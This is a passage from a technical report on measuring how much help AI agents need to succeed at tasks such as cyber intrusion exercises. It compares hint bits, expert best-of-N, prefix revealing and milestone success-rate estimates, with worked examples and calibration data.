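A reference solution is a human-written sequence of actions known to solve the task. The evaluator can feed it to the model and read off the probability that the model would have written each token, given the instructions, the earlier actions and the output of the tools. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model would produce exactly this solution, and its negative logarithm is the help in bits:

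bits = −[log2 P(token 1) + log2 P(token 2) + ... + log2 P(last token)]

Tokens to which the model assigns a high probability add almost no bits. A 200-token solution takes 30 bits if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and 200 bits if it gives each 0.5. Several stages with long solutions could easily total thousands of bits.

This measure takes little work, since no expert has to watch and the agent does not have to run. It also gives a number for every model, however weak. But like the ranking in expert best-of-N, it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial interface provides.

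A more serious problem is that the reference is usually only one of many solutions to a task. The agent's true success rate is at least as high as the probability of the reference, and it can be much higher. If a thousand equally probable scripts would work and differ only in their variable names, the number of bits calculated from the reference solution is about 10 higher than the number calculated from the success rate.

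The measure can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose Agent A has 64 equally probable ways of completing step 2, with a combined probability of 0.1. Each has a probability of 0.0016, so if the reference solution is one of them, the measure counts 9.3 bits of help for A. Suppose Agent B can complete the step only with the reference solution, which it produces with a probability of 0.01. The measure counts 6.6 bits for B, so B appears to need less help, although A is ten times as likely to complete the step.

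### The value of a hint as a ratio of success rates

Instead of looking at particular actions, an evaluator can measure what a hint does to the success rate:

value of a hint in bits = log2(success rate with the hint ÷ success rate without it)

A hint that doubles the success rate is worth one bit, and a hint that changes nothing is worth zero. The measure includes every way of solving the task and needs no prior. Unlike expert best-of-N, it also works for hints in ordinary language.

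In the five-step exercise, the step 2 hint multiplies Agent A's success rate by 10 and Agent B's by 100, so it is worth 3.3 bits to A and 6.6 to B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the step 2 hint | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Value of the step 4 hint | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Shortfall that remains with both hints | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total shortfall without hints | 5.5 | 12.2 |

Both agents used the same two hints on the hint ladder, but the hints gave A 5.1 bits of help and B 11.7 bits. The 6.6-bit difference equals the help B got from the step 2 hint, and with that hint B succeeds as often as A does alone.

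The values add up here because the two hints help with separate steps. If both hints revealed step 2, the second would add nothing for an agent that already had the first. A hint's value therefore depends on both the agent and the help it has already received. No hint can raise the success rate above 100%, so an agent that already succeeds half the time can gain at most one bit.

The same calculation puts the information levels from *AgentCyberRange* on a common scale. For GPT-5.5, the first level of web hints was worth about 1.0 bits and the second level of post-exploitation hints about 0.5. The gains were similar in percentage points, but the web hints doubled the success rate while the post-exploitation hints raised it by less than half. These ratios compare averages over many tasks, so a hint may have been worth much more or less on any one task.

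If an agent never succeeds without the hint, the ratio's denominator is zero and the hint appears to be worth infinitely many bits. The evaluator can make this less likely by starting the agent at step 2, where success rates are higher. Even so, if B succeeds once in 100 attempts at that step, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, and the hint could be worth from 4 to 12 bits. If B's true success rate is 1%, there is also a 37% chance that it fails all 100 attempts, which leaves the evaluator with no upper limit on the hint's value.

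### Why the same hint is worth different amounts

In classical information theory, a message contains the same amount of information whoever reads it. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses encryption to show why this amount is a poor guide to difficulty. Encrypting a sentence removes none of its information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a model that could easily tell whether the original sentence was positive or negative would have much more trouble classifying the encrypted version, because it cannot use the information in that form.

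They define the usable information in a single input as follows:

usable information = log2 P(right answer, given the input) − log2 P(right answer, given an empty input)

The two probabilities come from two copies of a model, one trained on inputs with their answers and the other on the answers alone. If the input raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.5, it contains one bit of usable information for that model. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is the logarithm of their ratio, so this measure has the same form as the value of a hint.

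The amounts vary between models. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different models' values had a correlation above 0.80 on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on a set about whether sentences are grammatical. Giving a single number for a hint without naming the agent that received it would therefore be misleading.

Applying the idea to hints requires two changes. First, the comparison has to be with the ordinary task description instead of an empty input, since the agent always receives the description. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses usable information to test datasets for flaws, includes a conditional version of the measure that accounts for what the model already has. REV, which *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023) describes in its survey of such metrics, is even closer to scoring a hint. It scores a written explanation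 by how much it contributes towards the right answer beyond what the question already contains. Second, the measure has to use the agent's success rate over all the ways of completing the task instead of the probability of one right answer.

Training two copies of a large model for every measurement would be expensive. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the training with two prompts containing a few worked examples, one with the inputs and one without. When they changed the examples, the new values usually agreed with the old ones, with a median correlation of 0.71, but in 23% of cases the correlation was below 0.3. They advise comparing values instead of relying on any single one, which is sensible for hints too.

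Usable information can be negative for a single input, when the model would have done better without it. The average over many inputs cannot be negative, because the definition assumes that a model can always learn to ignore an unhelpful input. An agent that reads a hint in its prompt may not be able to ignore it, so a distracting set of hints can have a negative average value for that agent. The evaluator should report that negative number instead of rounding it up to zero.

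### When bits are worth repeated attempts

An agent with a success rate of p needs 1/p independent attempts on average to succeed once, so an agent that is k bits short, with a success rate of 1/2^k, needs 2^k attempts. Each bit of help from a hint halves the expected number of attempts. The step 2 hint reduces A's average from 46 runs to fewer than 5, and B's from about 4,600 to 46. At AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per run, the hint saves A about 4 billion tokens and B about 450 billion.

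These are averages, so an agent that makes 2^k attempts at a success rate of 1/2^k can still fail. Unless k is very small, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 63%. Raising that to 95% takes about three times as many attempts.

Research on guessing relates bits of help to saved effort in a similar way. *Distributed Storage for Data Security* (Bracher, Hof and Lapidoth, 2014) studies how many guesses someone needs to find a password with the help of stored hints. A hint of k bits can take 2^k values, and it reduces the expected number of guesses by at most a factor of 2^k. *Guessing with a Bit of Help* (Weinberger and Shayevitz, 2018) studies how much a single bit helps someone guess a long random string of zeros and ones. One reliable bit halves the expected number of guesses. If the helper misreads each digit of the string 10% of the time and passes on the first one, the guesser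 still needs 60% as many guesses as without help. Likewise, an expert who sometimes misjudges which action makes progress provides less help than the nominal number of bits.

A person guessing a password rules out each wrong guess, but an agent that starts over on each attempt may repeat its mistakes. With eight equally likely options, a systematic search takes 4.5 guesses on average and independent attempts take 8, so keeping a record of failed attempts is worth nearly one bit.

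Trading bits for attempts also requires an easy way to recognise success. Bracher and colleagues contrast guessing a password, where the guesser can stop as soon as the account opens, with a task whose completion nobody can check, where the only safe course is to carry out every task the hint has not ruled out. Capture-the-flag exercises are like passwords, since the flag shows at once that an attempt has worked. During a long intrusion, an agent may have to follow a wrong route for hours before learning that it leads nowhere, and an expert who can rule it out early saves that work.

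The attempts must also be repeatable. An evaluator can restore a test network after every failure, but on a real network an account may lock after five wrong passwords, a failed exploit may crash the service it targets, and a clumsy scan may alert the defenders. An attacker who gets only one try cannot replace 3.3 bits of advice with ten attempts.

Finally, the attempts have to be independent. Suppose an agent's average success rate over 100 tasks is 10%. If it has a 10% chance on each task, it will solve about 65 of them when given ten attempts at each. If it always solves the same ten tasks and lacks a fact it needs for the other 90, it will still solve only ten, however many attempts it gets.

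Even when all these conditions hold, the exchange rate depends on whether the attacker can save progress. If Agent B has to restart the five-step exercise after every failure, it needs about 4,600 runs on average, or nearly 8,800 attempts at individual steps. If it can check each step and retry from there, it needs an average of 1/0.9 + 1/0.01 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.03 + 1/0.9, or about 137 attempts. For Agent A, the number of attempts falls from 96 to 17. B's shortfall is 12.2 bits in both cases, but an attacker who can save progress needs only about 1/64 as many attempts to make up for it.

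## Whether bits of help match the real success rate

If the conversion from expert bits to a success rate were accurate, an evaluator could use a few guided runs to estimate how often the agent would succeed alone, even when success is too rare to observe. In 2024, researchers tested the conversion mostly on tasks that agents solve fairly often, where the real success rate is easy to measure.

### The calibration test

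In *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, fidgetsinner and colleagues (2024) used ten tasks of two to eight steps, none of which involves hacking. The agent solves logic and mathematics problems, runs short Python programs and works in a terminal, and each step depends on the result of the one before. In one task, it calculates how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon. In the simplest, which has eight steps, it submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four.

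To find the real success rates, the researchers ran the agent 100 times on each task without help. They graded these runs both strictly, requiring the right value at every step in order, and leniently, requiring only the right final answer. An expert then guided three runs per task using expert best-of-N, and the researchers converted the bits of help into an estimated success rate. The forum post lists ten candidates per action, while the paper Højmark and colleagues published two months later lists sixteen, although the estimates are identical.

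| Task | Real rate, strict | Real rate, final answer only | Estimate from expert bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Debugging a program | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
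| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | below 0.05% |
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

Every estimate of the success rate is too low. The estimate is about 240 times too low for the doubling task, which GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always solves, and about 290 times too low for the Freon task, even by the strict grade. Only the estimate for the agent script task is close, and that may be luck, because the task's strict success rate of 1% is based on a single success in 100 runs.

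The estimates also put the tasks in the wrong order. The doubling task is the easiest of the ten and the agent script task is the hardest, yet the expert's picks came to about 8 bits on the doubling task and 7 on the agent script task. Across all ten tasks, the rank correlation between the estimate and the real rate is 0.24 with strict grading and 0.06 with lenient grading. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The milestone method did much better on the same tasks, but it also gave low estimates when only the final answer counted.

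Nine of the ten tasks had real success rates of at least 20%. Højmark and colleagues chose easier tasks because measuring a very low rate directly takes too many runs. Their results are therefore weak evidence about rare successes, the case the method was designed for. The cause of the error matters more, because it also affects hard tasks.

### Where the error comes from

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. Instead of waiting for the event, the researcher samples from a different distribution in which it is common, then multiplies each result by a weight:

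weight = probability under the original distribution ÷ probability under the sampling distribution

The average of the weighted results correctly estimates the original probability. Højmark and colleagues point out that expert best-of-N has the same structure. The original distribution is the agent acting alone, and the sampling distribution is the agent with an expert choosing among its proposals.

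At step 1 of the five-step exercise, 90% of Agent A's proposals are right. Suppose an expert always finds a right proposal on the list and picks one of the right ones at random. Each right action is then 1/0.9 times as likely as it would be without the expert, so the correct weight is 0.9, or 0.15 bits. Expert best-of-N gives the step a weight of at most 1/2, or at least one bit, which implies that A would complete it no more than half the time without help, when its actual success rate is 90%.

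This one-bit minimum seems to explain the whole error on the doubling task. Eight picks of the first candidate count as 8 bits, and 1/2^8 is 0.39%, which matches the published estimate after rounding.

On difficult steps, the count of bits tends to be too high for another reason. If a tenth of the proposals are right, the first right one is in tenth place on average. The correct weight is 1/10, but the method assigns 1/(10 × 11) = 1/110. The prior falls roughly with the square of the position, so a pick far down the list counts as about twice as many bits as it should.

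Correct weights would also account for failed runs, which the test left out. Only 15% of Agent B's lists of 16 contain a right action at step 2. If each of these successes had a weight of 0.067 and each failure counted as zero, the average would be 0.01, B's true success rate at that step.

In practice, the correct weight is hard to calculate. The expert takes the first useful action on a sorted list, so the chance of a given pick depends on which other actions could have appeared above it and how the expert would have judged them. The expert may also avoid routes that the agent would have used successfully. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this under-coverage. When the sampling distribution rarely includes routes that matter under the original distribution, a few very large weights dominate the estimate,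 or the estimate misses those routes.

### The padding argument

Højmark and colleagues also argue that no formula could convert expert bits into accurate success rates. Suppose an easy task takes 3 bits of help and the agent solves it 90% of the time, while a hard task takes 10 bits and the agent solves it 0.1% of the time. Each trivial step added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after finding a bug, takes at least one more bit but barely changes the success rate. With seven such steps at one bit each, the easy task also takes 10 bits, but the agent still solves it about 90% of the time. A formula based only on the number of bits must give both tasks the same success rate, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

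The problem is worse on long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle requiring about a million moves. An expert who approved the first candidate at every move would supply about a million bits of help by this count, although the system needs none.

A different prior reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the prior gave the first candidate a probability of 99%, a trivial step would add only 0.014 bits, and about 70 of them would add up to one bit. But the other positions would share the remaining 1%, so picking the second candidate would add at least 6.6 bits.

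Dividing the total by the number of actions creates the opposite problem, because trivial steps lower the average and make a hard task look easier. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) addresses a related problem in searching for unsafe behaviour. The probability of an agent's complete output shrinks exponentially with its length, so the search uses a probability cutoff that depends on length. This cutoff makes sense for comparing outputs of similar length, but it doesn't measure how many of an agent's actions were difficult, which is needed to estimate the success rate.

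### Agents A and B with an expert

We can work out what an expert would report for Agents A and B by assuming that each step of the five-step exercise takes one action and that the candidates appear in random order. The random order is a simplification because the real list puts the most probable candidates first, which can move the right action up or down.

Typical positions for A's first right action are 1, 10, 1, 3 and 1. These count as 1 + 6.78 + 1 + 3.58 + 1 bits of help, or about 13.4 bits, which corresponds to a success rate of 1 in 10,560. A's true rate is 1 in 46, so the estimate is about 230 times too low. Subtracting the one-bit minimum from each pick would leave 8.4 bits, which would still underestimate the rate by a factor of seven.

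The average position is tenth for an endless list, but a list of 16 cuts off the worst cases. If the evaluator averages the bits counted for help over the guided runs that A completes with such lists, the total is about 11.5 bits, and the estimate is about 65 times too low.

B usually gets no score. Its list contains a right action 15% of the time at step 2 and 39% of the time at step 4, so it finishes only about 6% of guided runs. The expert was supposed to help with agents that, like B, always fail alone, but in an evaluation with three guided runs, there is an 84% chance that B finishes none of them.

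### Ranking agents on one task

An evaluator who wants to know which of two agents is more able may not need a success rate. The bits only have to rank the agents correctly on the same task. The calibration test does not rule this out, because only one model attempted each task. If both agents take the same number of actions, the minimum bits counted for each action also cancel out. In Google's Gemma 2 report, the bit totals ranked three models in the same order as their completed stages, which gives some support to using bits this way.

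The exercise also gives it some support. In the guided runs that they finish, A averages 11.5 bits and B 14.7. The order is right, but the 3.2-bit gap is only about half the real difference of 6.6, and A's total has a standard deviation of about 3 bits from run to run. The share of guided runs finished, which is a simpler measure, separates the agents far better, at 81% for A and 6% for B.

Differences in working style could reverse the ranking. If A checked its work after each step and the expert always approved the first check on the list, the five checks would add 5 bits and raise A's average to 16.5, above B's 14.7. If checking also prevented mistakes, A would become more capable but appear to need more help. The evaluator can limit this effect by using the same scaffolding for both agents and allowing one command per action, but one agent may still use more commands. Ranking by bits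 is reasonable for agents that divide the work in similar ways, such as successive versions of one model, provided the same expert guides them all.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

In the forum post, Højmark and colleagues proposed a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. The evaluator samples ten possible next actions and keeps any duplicates. The expert counts how many of the ten would make progress, then picks the best one for the agent to carry out. If three of the ten would make progress, the step's estimated success rate is 30%. The evaluator multiplies the rates of all the steps to estimate the task's success rate, and counts a guided run that fails as zero.

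Trivial steps now barely lower the estimated success rate. The calculation adds 0.02 to both the success count and the failure count, to leave a slight chance of failure, so ten useful actions out of ten give a rate of 99.8%. Multiplied over eight such steps, that gives 98.4%, which is the published estimate for the doubling task, compared with a real rate of 96%.

The ratio was also close to the real success rate on several harder tasks. With strict grading, its estimate was 30% for debugging a program, matching the real rate, and 36% for Secret Santa, where the real rate was 38%. It was much too low for Freon volume, at 24% against 58%, and too high for Fibonacci square, at 37% against 27%. Its rank correlation with the real rates was 0.84 under strict grading and 0.77 under lenient grading. These results are promising but preliminary, because they come from only three guided runs on each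 of ten tasks.

Højmark and colleagues question two assumptions behind the ratio. The first is that an action the expert rejects can never lead to success. A capable agent may notice its mistake and recover. If Agent A recovered from a tenth of its wrong moves at step 2, its real success rate there would be 19%, but the expert would still judge about one proposal in ten useful. This error grows as models get better at correcting themselves.

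Second, the ratio assumes that all useful actions leave the agent equally well placed. The expert continues from the best one, while the agent alone might have chosen a clumsier one that made later steps harder. If half of the useful actions led to a 90% chance of success on the next step and half to a 30% chance, the true average would be 60%, but the expert would observe only the 90% branch. This assumption makes estimates too high, while the first makes them too low, so an estimate may be accurate only because the two errors cancel.

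Even if both assumptions hold, the ratio works poorly for very weak agents. For A, the average of many guided runs would approach the true 2.2%. B has a 90% chance of offering no useful action among its ten at step 2 and scoring zero for the run. If B offers exactly one useful action at each of steps 2 and 4, the estimate is about 0.7%, or 33 times its true rate. B's average over very many runs would still be correct, but most evaluations would give an estimate of zero and a few would give one that is far too high. An expert would have to read about 300 of B's proposals at step 2 to have a 95% chance of seeing a useful one.

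That much reading takes a lot of work. A language model could in principle do it, but Højmark and colleagues warn against using language models to grade tasks with low success rates, because the model would be judging solutions to problems it cannot reliably solve. The developers of the Towers of Hanoi system avoid this difficulty by testing a random sample of steps to estimate the success rate per step. They can do this because the right move is known at every point, which is rarely true of a hacking task.

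### Rare-event methods since 2024

No later study appears to have repeated the test of expert bits or used them on a cyber task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) discusses expert bits but reanalyses only a milestone record from Phuong and colleagues, in which a model failed ten runs at each of four stages. The paper estimates how many attempts at individual stages the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success rates from the prepared states are at least as high as those in real use, which can't be checked from the record.

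On cyber tasks, evaluators have estimated conditional success rates without an expert. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark that divides the exploitation of software flaws into levels, reports how often an agent that reaches one level also reaches the next. Four of its nine agents could trigger the flaw but rarely reached the next level. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI's work with the security company Irregular, found that larger token budgets increase success rates, so some agents that seem unable to complete a task may only need more tokens.

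The paper by Højmark and colleagues leaves out the Expert Completion Ratio and recommends established methods for estimating rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted this method to text generation:

1. The software starts a fixed number of responses, each with an equal share of a total weight of one.
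2. At set points, it pauses and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event.
3. It gives each group about the same number of places. Small groups gain copies and crowded groups lose members, but each group's total weight stays the same.
4. When all the responses are finished, the estimate is the combined weight of those in which the event occurred.

If the software splits a promising response into ten copies, each copy has a tenth of the original weight. Expert best-of-N has no such exact weighting. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the software forms the groups, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

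One experiment tested the weighted method by estimating how often a small story-writing model continues an innocent opening with toxic text. More than a million ordinary samples gave a reference rate of about 1 in 80,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling with 14,336 samples would find no toxic story in about 84% of evaluations. The best version of the weighted method gave an estimate of zero in only 3% of 40 repeats, and its estimates averaged within 5% of the reference rate. Individual estimates still varied widely, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With random groups, it gave an estimate of zero in 91% of repeats.

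*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which multiplies the probabilities of passing a series of levels. This resembles the milestone method, except that the software sets the levels during the run, based on the scores so far.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on single text responses. Applying it to a cyber agent would mean copying the test network and the agent's memory at every pause, and judging how promising a half-finished intrusion is, which a human expert could do. A mistaken judgement would make their method's estimate noisier but leave its average correct, whereas under expert best-of-N it changes the number of bits counted.

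## Counting the tokens and steps supplied

Measuring help in bits takes a lot of work, because an expert has to pick actions or the evaluator has to estimate success rates with and without a hint. It is much easier to count the tokens of text that the agent receives or the steps of the task that someone completes for it, and the evaluator has this number before the run starts. But a long hint may help far less than a short one that gives away the solution.

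### Token counts

Suppose an agent has to find a lost recipe on a practice machine with 64 folders. The hint "Look in the archive folder." takes six tokens, if each word and the full stop count as one token. An evaluator could also write: "Before you go any further, it may be worth thinking about where older documents tend to end up on a machine like this one. People often move files they no longer need into a separate place, and in this particular case the place you want to check is the folder with the name archive on it." This version gives the same useful fact in about sixty tokens. If the agent would otherwise have opened folders at random, either hint is worth up to six bits, but the second uses about ten times as many tokens.

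A very short hint can also remove all the difficulty. A three-digit lock has 1,000 possible combinations, and stating the right one takes at most three tokens. A 500-token explanation of how the lock works still leaves all 1,000 combinations to try.

*Efficient Thought Space Exploration Through Strategic Intervention* (2025) describes a method in which one language model, the hinter, corrects another model's work on a maths problem by writing the next few tokens. With hints of 1 to 32 tokens, performance rose most between one token and four, then more slowly and roughly in proportion to length. The first few tokens therefore helped more than later ones, probably because they set the direction of the reasoning.

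Extra text can also change results for reasons unrelated to its content. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) controls for this. During training on physics problems, one version of a model received hints on how to set up each problem, which were gradually withdrawn, and another received a checklist of the same length with no such content. The version with hints beat the other on only one benchmark, by 3.9 points. This comparison measures what a model retains after the hints stop, not how much they help at the time. Still, an evaluator who gives an agent a 60-token hint should also test it with 60 tokens of irrelevant text.

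### Compressed length

Compressing a hint before measuring its length reduces how much padding adds to the count. A program such as gzip shortens a text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones, and the evaluator counts the bytes that remain. To avoid counting words the agent already has from the task description, the evaluator can compress the description alone, then compress the description and hint together, and subtract the first size from the second.

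Compression discounts repeated text but not irrelevant text. Ten copies of a hint compress to little more than the size of one, but the long version of the archive hint repeats few phrases, so it stays much longer than the short version even when compressed. A random string of sixty characters barely compresses, although it is useless to the agent.

A language model can compress a hint better because it predicts ordinary phrasing. The length of the hint is then its surprisal, which the evaluator calculates in the same way as the bits of a reference solution. An unexpected folder name adds much more to the total than a predictable phrase does. But the name of the wrong folder can add as much as the name of the right one, so surprisal measures how unexpected a hint is rather than how useful it is.

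### Revealing part of a solution

The evaluator can reveal the opening part of a reference solution, called a prefix, and let the agent continue from there, rather than write hints. The measure of help is the fraction of the solution revealed, from 0 to 1. Most of the data on this measure come from training, where researchers use prefixes to help models learn from hard problems. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes successful answers more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, but a prefix can help some attempts succeed.

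*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) explains that prefixes can have such large effects because the chance of finding a correct solution by random exploration falls exponentially with the solution's length. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, and each revealed step doubles its chance.

Real solutions are less even. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, examined 100 maths problems and had a model write 100 answers to each problem at every hint level. On a hard problem, success typically stayed near zero while the prefix was short, rose quickly as the prefix came to include the critical steps, and then levelled off. They describe the curve with a formula from item response theory, which psychologists use to relate a person's ability to the chance of answering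 a test question correctly:

success rate = b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(−k(p + μ)))

Here p is the fraction revealed, b is the chance of success by guessing, k is the steepness of the curve, and μ represents the model's ability relative to the problem's difficulty. The starting point, slope and upper end of the curves differed between problems, so revealing 40% of a solution can barely help on one problem and give a model nearly all the help it needs on another.

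Li and colleagues found that the formula could fit every pattern they observed, and that three or four measured points were enough to choose a prefix giving about 50% success. So the formula is useful for adjusting difficulty, but this is weak evidence for the curve's exact shape, since a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass close to almost any three points. The prefixes could also grow only in large jumps, because the solutions were meant to have five steps or fewer.

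A longer prefix does not always help. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, tested a model on 512 hard maths problems with prefixes revealing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the solution, and later measured success at other lengths during training. In about 6% of comparisons between neighbouring lengths, the success rate fell as the prefix grew. This mostly happened with long prefixes written in a style unlike the model's own. The initial test used only four attempts per problem at each length, so chance may have produced some of these falls and hidden others.

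Beliaev's method adjusts the prefixes during training to keep the average success rate near 50%, where the model learns most, and then withdraws them. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler rule that sets each problem's prefix according to whether the model solved the problem in the previous round. It keeps a guided answer only if it scores better than every unguided answer from the same round. As with a hint ladder, an evaluator needs unguided attempts for comparison, but a single better answer is weak evidence that the prefix helped. An agent with a 10% success rate and a useless prefix will fail four unguided attempts and then succeed on the guided one in 6.6% of trials.

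Even when a prefix does cause the success, the model may have made little progress on the problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces hint reliance, which measures how strongly a correct answer depends on the hint compared with the original question. High reliance suggests that the hint acted as a shortcut, for instance by giving away the result. The paper's analysis shows that hints with lower reliance do more to improve later success without hints. So when two hints of equal length both lead to a correct answer, the model may still be closer to solving the problem alone in one case than in the other.

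The length of the prefix is also a poor measure of how much work remains. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) therefore selects prefixes by multiplying the surprisal of the part of the solution still hidden by the probability that the model finds a different correct ending. On a hard problem, the product is close to zero with no prefix, because the model almost never succeeds. It is also close to zero with a nearly complete prefix, because the part still hidden has almost no surprisal.

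These studies use text problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers a program can check. The curves may not have the same shape for cyber agents.

### Starting from a prepared state

A prefix for a maths problem is only text, but the earlier steps in a cyber task also change the machines, for example by creating accounts or opening connections. The evaluator therefore has to put the test network into the state those steps would have produced and give the agent any information it would have gathered on the way. The evaluator then measures help as the number of steps already done.

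The table shows how often Agents A and B finish the five-step exercise from each prepared state.

| Steps already done | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 0.022% |
| Step 1 | 2.4% | 0.024% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 24% | 2.4% |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 27% | 2.7% |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 90% | 90% |

The agent's chance of success rises sharply after step 2 and again after step 4. Completing step 3 for the agent adds one to the count of supplied steps, just as completing step 2 does, but multiplies its chance of success by only 1.1.

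As with hint ladders, the result depends on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 50%, the success rate many training methods aim for, both agents need four steps done for them. At 20%, A needs two and B still needs four.

Counting tokens instead of steps could distort the result further. Suppose the reference solution takes 40 tokens for step 1, 10 for step 2, 200 for step 3, 30 for step 4 and 20 for step 5. The first two steps make up 17% of the text, and revealing them makes A 11 times as likely to succeed. Revealing step 3 as well raises the share revealed to 83% but adds only three percentage points to A's success rate.

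### The milestone method

The milestone method multiplies the success rates that the evaluator measures from each prepared state to estimate the success rate on the whole task:

P(whole task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × ... × P(last stage | all earlier stages)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula holds only if every successful run passes through the same stages in the same order and each prepared state is a fair substitute for the states the agent would reach on its own.

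With ten runs per stage, Agent A is expected to succeed 9, 1, 9, 3 and 9 times. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 gives 2.187%, its true success rate. The evaluator gets this estimate without seeing A finish the whole exercise.

A single evaluation can still give a wrong estimate. A has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs at step 2 and a 3% chance of failing all ten at step 4. Either result makes the product zero, so about 37% of evaluations would give A an estimate of zero. B has a 90% chance of showing no success at step 2 and a 74% chance of showing none at step 4, so its estimate would be zero in more than 97% of evaluations.

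Phuong and colleagues avoid estimates of zero with a Bayesian calculation that assumes, before the test, that every possible success rate for a stage is equally likely. After s successes in n runs, the average estimate for the stage is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so ten failures give 1/12, or 8.3%. If B's counts are 9, 0, 9, 0 and 9, multiplying these averages gives 0.4%, about 18 times B's true rate. The estimates for the two stages that matter most come mainly from the assumption.

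Højmark and colleagues prove that, when the formula's conditions hold and each stage gets as many runs as there would be complete runs, the milestone estimate never has a larger variance than the result of complete runs. For Agent A, ten runs per stage give a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for ten complete runs. But ten runs at each of five stages take 50 step attempts, enough for about 24 complete runs, because most of A's complete runs end at step 2. Those 24 runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.0 points, so the milestone estimate's advantage is small when both methods use the same number of step attempts.

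The evaluator can improve the estimate by doing more runs at the hard stages. With 27 runs at step 2, 14 at step 4 and 3 at each of the others, the total is still 50, but the standard deviation falls to 1.9 points and the chance that A's estimate is zero falls from 37% to 7%. A few trial runs would usually be enough to find the hard stages. This helps much less with B, whose estimate would still be zero about 92% of the time.

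### Testing the milestone estimates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on the same ten tasks they used to test expert bits. They ran the agent 100 times per stage. For each run at a later stage, the software picked one of the agent's own successful runs at random, restored its transcript and remaining number of messages, and let the agent continue. They then compared the estimates with the real success rates.

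The estimates were accurate when a complete run had to pass every milestone in order. Only one of the ten real rates fell outside the 97.5% interval around its estimate. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside their intervals, all above. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Real rate, strict | Real rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
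| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

Some of the seven misses are more serious than others. The real rate for the Collatz task is less than a percentage point above the upper limit, and a rate measured over 100 runs can easily be off by four points, so that miss could be chance. The gaps for the Freon task and the scavenger hunt are far too large to be chance.

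Many of the estimates are too low, but the order in which they rank the tasks is almost right. Their rank correlation with the real rates is 0.99 under strict grading and 0.95 when only the final answer counts. For expert bits, the correlations are 0.24 and 0.06.

The estimates are low mainly because agents can solve a task without passing the chosen milestones. On the marathon task, the researchers expected the agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour. On another task, an agent that had failed the earlier steps still had a one in twelve chance of guessing the next result. An agent may also complete a stage without submitting the result in the form the grader expects.

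Højmark and colleagues note that some tasks have no natural order, such as a crossword or a large program whose bugs can be fixed in any sequence. They chose test tasks whose steps depended on each other, so a more open task would probably produce larger errors. An intrusion often offers several routes. If Agent A could also finish the exercise by an unplanned route in 3% of runs, its real success rate would be about 5%, but the milestone estimate would remain 2.2%.

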